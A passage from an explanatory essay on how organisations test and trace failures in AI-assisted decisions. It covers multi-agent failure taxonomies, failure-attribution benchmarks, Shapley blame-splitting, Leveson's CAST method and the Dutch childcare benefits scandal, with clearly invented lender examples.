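A tutorial on logical reasoning helped people who had misjudged their own performance assess it more accurately, but it did not detectably improve their answers when the AI misled them.

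All these experiments tested individuals. Liu suggests giving a whole organisation the same bad advice to see whether its separate checks and ways of overriding the model keep the service going, but has not yet tried this. Tests with inserted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought of, and staff who suspect a test may be unusually careful.

### Swapping parts and following silent cases

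When a check fails, the organisation can change one part and see whether the failure follows it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends ruling out faults in the test itself before blaming an agent. Here are invented results for a lender that tries a new model and a new rule for choosing which cases reviewers see:

| Errors per 1,000 cases | Old rule | New rule |
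|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 40 |
| New model | 55 | 15 |

The new model alone removes five errors and the new rule alone removes 20, but together they remove 45. This could happen if the rule sends reviewers the cases the model is least sure about, and only the new model's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. Swapping one part at a time would not have revealed the extra 20. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since six parts with two versions each make 64 systems. The organisation also cannot swap some parts, such as a law or a court.

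Finally, someone has to review the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 appeal and 40 win. An independent reviewer takes a random sample of 90 of the 900 who did not appeal, decides each case before seeing the original verdict, and finds that 18 refusals were wrong. That suggests about 180 wrongful refusals among the 900, though the true number could plausibly be from about 120 to 270. Appeals alone would have exposed only 40 of roughly 220 mistakes. The sample still leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal, and it won't reveal errors that the reviewer would also make.

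### Kinds of failure in teams of agents

These tests can show that a system fails, but working out how usually requires reading its records. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of seven popular systems for building teams of agents into 14 types. The types fall into three groups:

- **System design** (about 44% of failures), such as repeating finished steps or not knowing when to stop
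- **Misalignment between agents** (about 32%), such as drifting off the task or not asking for missing information
- **Checking** (about 24%), such as stopping too early or approving faulty work

Changing a system's design can improve its results without a better model. Clearer role instructions raised the success rate of one team of programming agents by 9.4 percentage points, and rearranging the agents raised it by 15.6 points.

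A taxonomy shows which kinds of repair are likely to be worthwhile across many failures, but it doesn't identify the step that ruined a particular run. People find it harder to agree on that step than on the type of failure. Cemri and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of 0.88 on the type, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a similar scale, the annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) initially reached 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

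### Finding the agent and the step at fault

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could trace such failures. They defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and chose the earliest if a run contained several. Three experts spent more than 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

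GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once. It found the right step more often when it read one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

Later methods have done much better. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps backwards and forwards. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists shared. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another left out the film in tenth place when it compared the lists at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. Using the map, the model traced the wrong total back to the omission at step 16.

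Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked newer models directly, while Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a detector on a model's internal activity. All used the runs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled, which include short ones averaging nine steps and long ones averaging 29:

| Method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
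|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | Short and long | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Map of dependencies (Deng and colleagues) | Short and long | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | Long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Trained detector (Jin and colleagues) | Short | Not reported | 45.4% |
| Trained detector (Jin and colleagues) | Long | Not reported | 33.3% |

The best method still misses the faulty step in almost half of the runs. Methods do far better when researchers insert the errors themselves. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of such runs, and Jin and colleagues found it in 91.4% after training on similar examples. This is partly because inserted errors are easier to spot. One model that simply read the whole record found 69.7% of inserted errors but only 17.9% of natural ones. An organisation that tests its checks with inserted errors should therefore expect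 them to catch a smaller share of real ones.

The labels may also be too strict. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 runs disagreed about the steps at fault in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another saw nothing wrong with starting by writing code. The paper concludes that models seemed poor at tracing failures mainly because the tests accepted only one answer. This explains some of the low scores, but Deng and colleagues nearly tripled the simple method's accuracy using the same labels, so the method itself caused much of the original shortfall.

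Tracing a failure can also give more than one useful answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, the earliest point at which a run went off course in a way that led to failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that the main problem is often that agents don't correct a mistake after receiving better evidence. In that case, improving how agents check for mistakes may help more than preventing the original one.

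If the records fit several explanations, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the verdict "unresolved". An unreliable tracing method can still be useful over many runs. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, although they were often wrong about individual runs.

### When two faults cause one harm

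Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants a year, and each refusal requires both a wrong score from the model and a reviewer who skips the check that would have caught it. Correcting the scores would prevent all 100 refusals, and so would making sure that nobody skips the check. If we measure each fault's share of the blame by the share of the harm that fixing it would prevent, each fault gets 100%, for a total of 200%.

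Zhang and colleagues' rule avoids counting the harm twice by choosing the earliest decisive error, but it puts all the blame on the score merely because the score comes first. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, treats the two faults equally. It adds the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the harm that each one adds:

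| Order | Added by the wrong score | Added by the skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| Score, then check | 0 | 100 |
| Check, then score | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The shares now add up to 100%, but the lender can't work out from them what to repair. Suppose instead that either fault alone would cause all 100 refusals. Whichever fault comes first in the order adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each fault's average is again 50. Yet repairing one fault would prevent no refusals, because the other would still cause them all. Each fault's Shapley value is therefore the same whether the lender needs to make one repair or two.

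*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests another rule for joint errors, which is to blame the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. This is closer to what someone making repairs needs to know, but the rule can't distinguish between two faults that are each enough to cause the harm, since the harm would still occur if only one were corrected.

The choice of repair also depends on cost. Suppose the harm occurs only when both faults are present, and enforcing the check costs £30,000 while correcting the scores costs £200,000. The lender should then enforce the check, unless the wrong scores do other damage. Dividing its effort between the faults according to blame would be worse. If this halved the frequency of each fault, and the two occurred independently, 25 of the 100 refusals would remain.

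Shares of blame also depend on how someone divides up the system. If an appeals officer also had to make a mistake for anyone to be harmed, each of the three faults would get a third of the blame. The model's share would fall from 50% to 33%, even though the model had not changed.

### Looking for a missing control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method of accident analysis called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats an accident as a sign that the controls meant to keep a system within safe limits were missing or inadequate, and it does not try to divide blame. The method suits accidents that arise from interactions between components, even when every component works as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the possibility of such accidents as a reason for checking whole systems.

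When the lender's team of agents accepted a forged payslip, it broke the limit that the lender must not lend based on forged documents. Investigators would begin with that limit. They would then draw a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. They would ask what each agent and person was responsible for, what information each had, and why each one's action made sense at the time. Finally, they would look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or safeguards that had eroded.

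All three agents had followed their instructions, but none had been assigned to compare the employer on the payslip with the names on the bank statement. The manager could have assigned that job, so investigators would also ask whether it ever learned about past forgeries. If not, the lender should add the comparison and report every confirmed forgery to whoever writes the instructions. If the lender only replaced one of the agents with a more accurate one, the comparison would still not be made.

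This approach finds causes that a search for the step at fault would miss, but its conclusions are harder to test. Two investigators may draw different diagrams, and after an accident an investigator can nearly always think of a control that would have prevented it. The lender can test a proposed control by inserting forged payslips and counting how many the control catches.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

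The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) recounts that between 2004 and 2019, parents had to repay the full allowance they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

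The system went wrong in how it defined fraud. A fraud investigation could begin with "an administrative error without malicious intent", according to an AP report on the first parliamentary inquiry. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, later told MPs that the government "applies the word fraud to anyone who makes a misstep" (quoted in NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). If officials count every paperwork error as fraud, a campaign that finds many errors will look like a success.

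The penalty caused much of the harm. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year and she receives €10,000 towards it, but she can prove only €11,400 of her payments. A proportionate rule would reclaim 5% of the allowance, or €500, while the "all or nothing" approach would reclaim the full €10,000.

### What the risk model did and what others did

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report from that first inquiry, did not cover the tax authority's risk profiles, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated separately. In 2020 the regulator found that the tax authority had acted unlawfully and discriminated by using applicants' nationality in a system that automatically marked some applications as high-risk. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

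The model therefore affected who came under suspicion but not the size of the penalty. If officials had chosen applications at random, they would have singled out fewer people because of their nationality, but a parent with a €600 gap in her receipts would still have owed €10,000. A model that was better at predicting paperwork errors could have done more harm by finding more parents like her. The inquiry also describes a group-based approach, in which officials knowingly risked pursuing law-abiding parents.

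The law that the cabinet and parliament adopted had no hardship clause, and the committee blamed both for passing such inflexible legislation while politicians clamoured for action against fraud. The evidence on parliament's role is weaker, because the committee consisted of MPs and its task did not include examining the House. A second inquiry, published as the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how the scandal could have happened. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that stricter fraud laws had led agencies to punish innocent mistakes more harshly, while digitisation and budget cuts left people with less help with their forms.

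The tax authority applied the law especially harshly. Besides demanding full repayment, it labelled parents as malicious or grossly negligent, which prevented them from arranging to pay in instalments. Parents lost their allowance without being told why, according to NL Times (2020), so it was hard for them to dispute the decision.

The committee found that the courts, which should have been an independent check, helped to keep up the ruthless application of the rules for years and went beyond what the law required. Officials could then cite the courts' approval as a reason to carry on. Similarly, when a panel of models shares an error, the models' agreement increases confidence but adds little evidence.

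Whether this was a system-level failure depends on the standard used to judge each part. Officials who valued efficiency and followed the case law could think they were doing well. The committee judged each institution by whether it took account of people's individual circumstances, and by that standard the legislators, the tax authority and the courts had all failed.

### Why the warnings did not stop it

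*Unprecedented injustice* records a series of warnings:

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | A parliamentary motion about parents at De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency | No change of approach |
| August 2013 | Social affairs officials warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents | Full repayment continued |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Letters to the social affairs minister | Full repayment continued |
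| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman's report on several hundred families | Officials saw an isolated case that they had already resolved |
| October 2019 | Rulings on "all or nothing" by the Council of State, the highest court for such cases | The approach ended around this time |

The information did not reach anyone who had both the power to stop the practice and a clear duty to do so. The social affairs ministry was responsible for the policy, while the finance ministry ran the payments. In Leveson's terms, there was feedback, but no control that had to respond to it. The committee lists other explanations from officials, including the courts' approval, fear of the cost and fear of bad publicity, and accepts none of them as an excuse. It also found that ministries kept poor records and gave parliament late, incomplete or inaccurate information.

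Some of the steps described above could have exposed the problem earlier. Testing the system with a fictitious file for an honest parent with a small gap in her receipts would have shown that neither officials nor procedures reduced the repayment demand. A random sample of repayment orders, including those nobody had challenged, would have tested the belief that the Ombudsman had found an isolated case. Investigations published in March 2020 showed that the problems were much more widespread than that.

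Neither test would have forced anyone to act. The inquiries reconstructed events but could not rerun them with a different law or court ruling, so they can't show how many families each repair would have spared. Still, proportionate repayment would fairly clearly have been the most useful repair. A fair risk model would have protected people from suspicion based on their nationality, but proportionate repayment would have limited the damage to any parent who made a small error, however officials had selected her.
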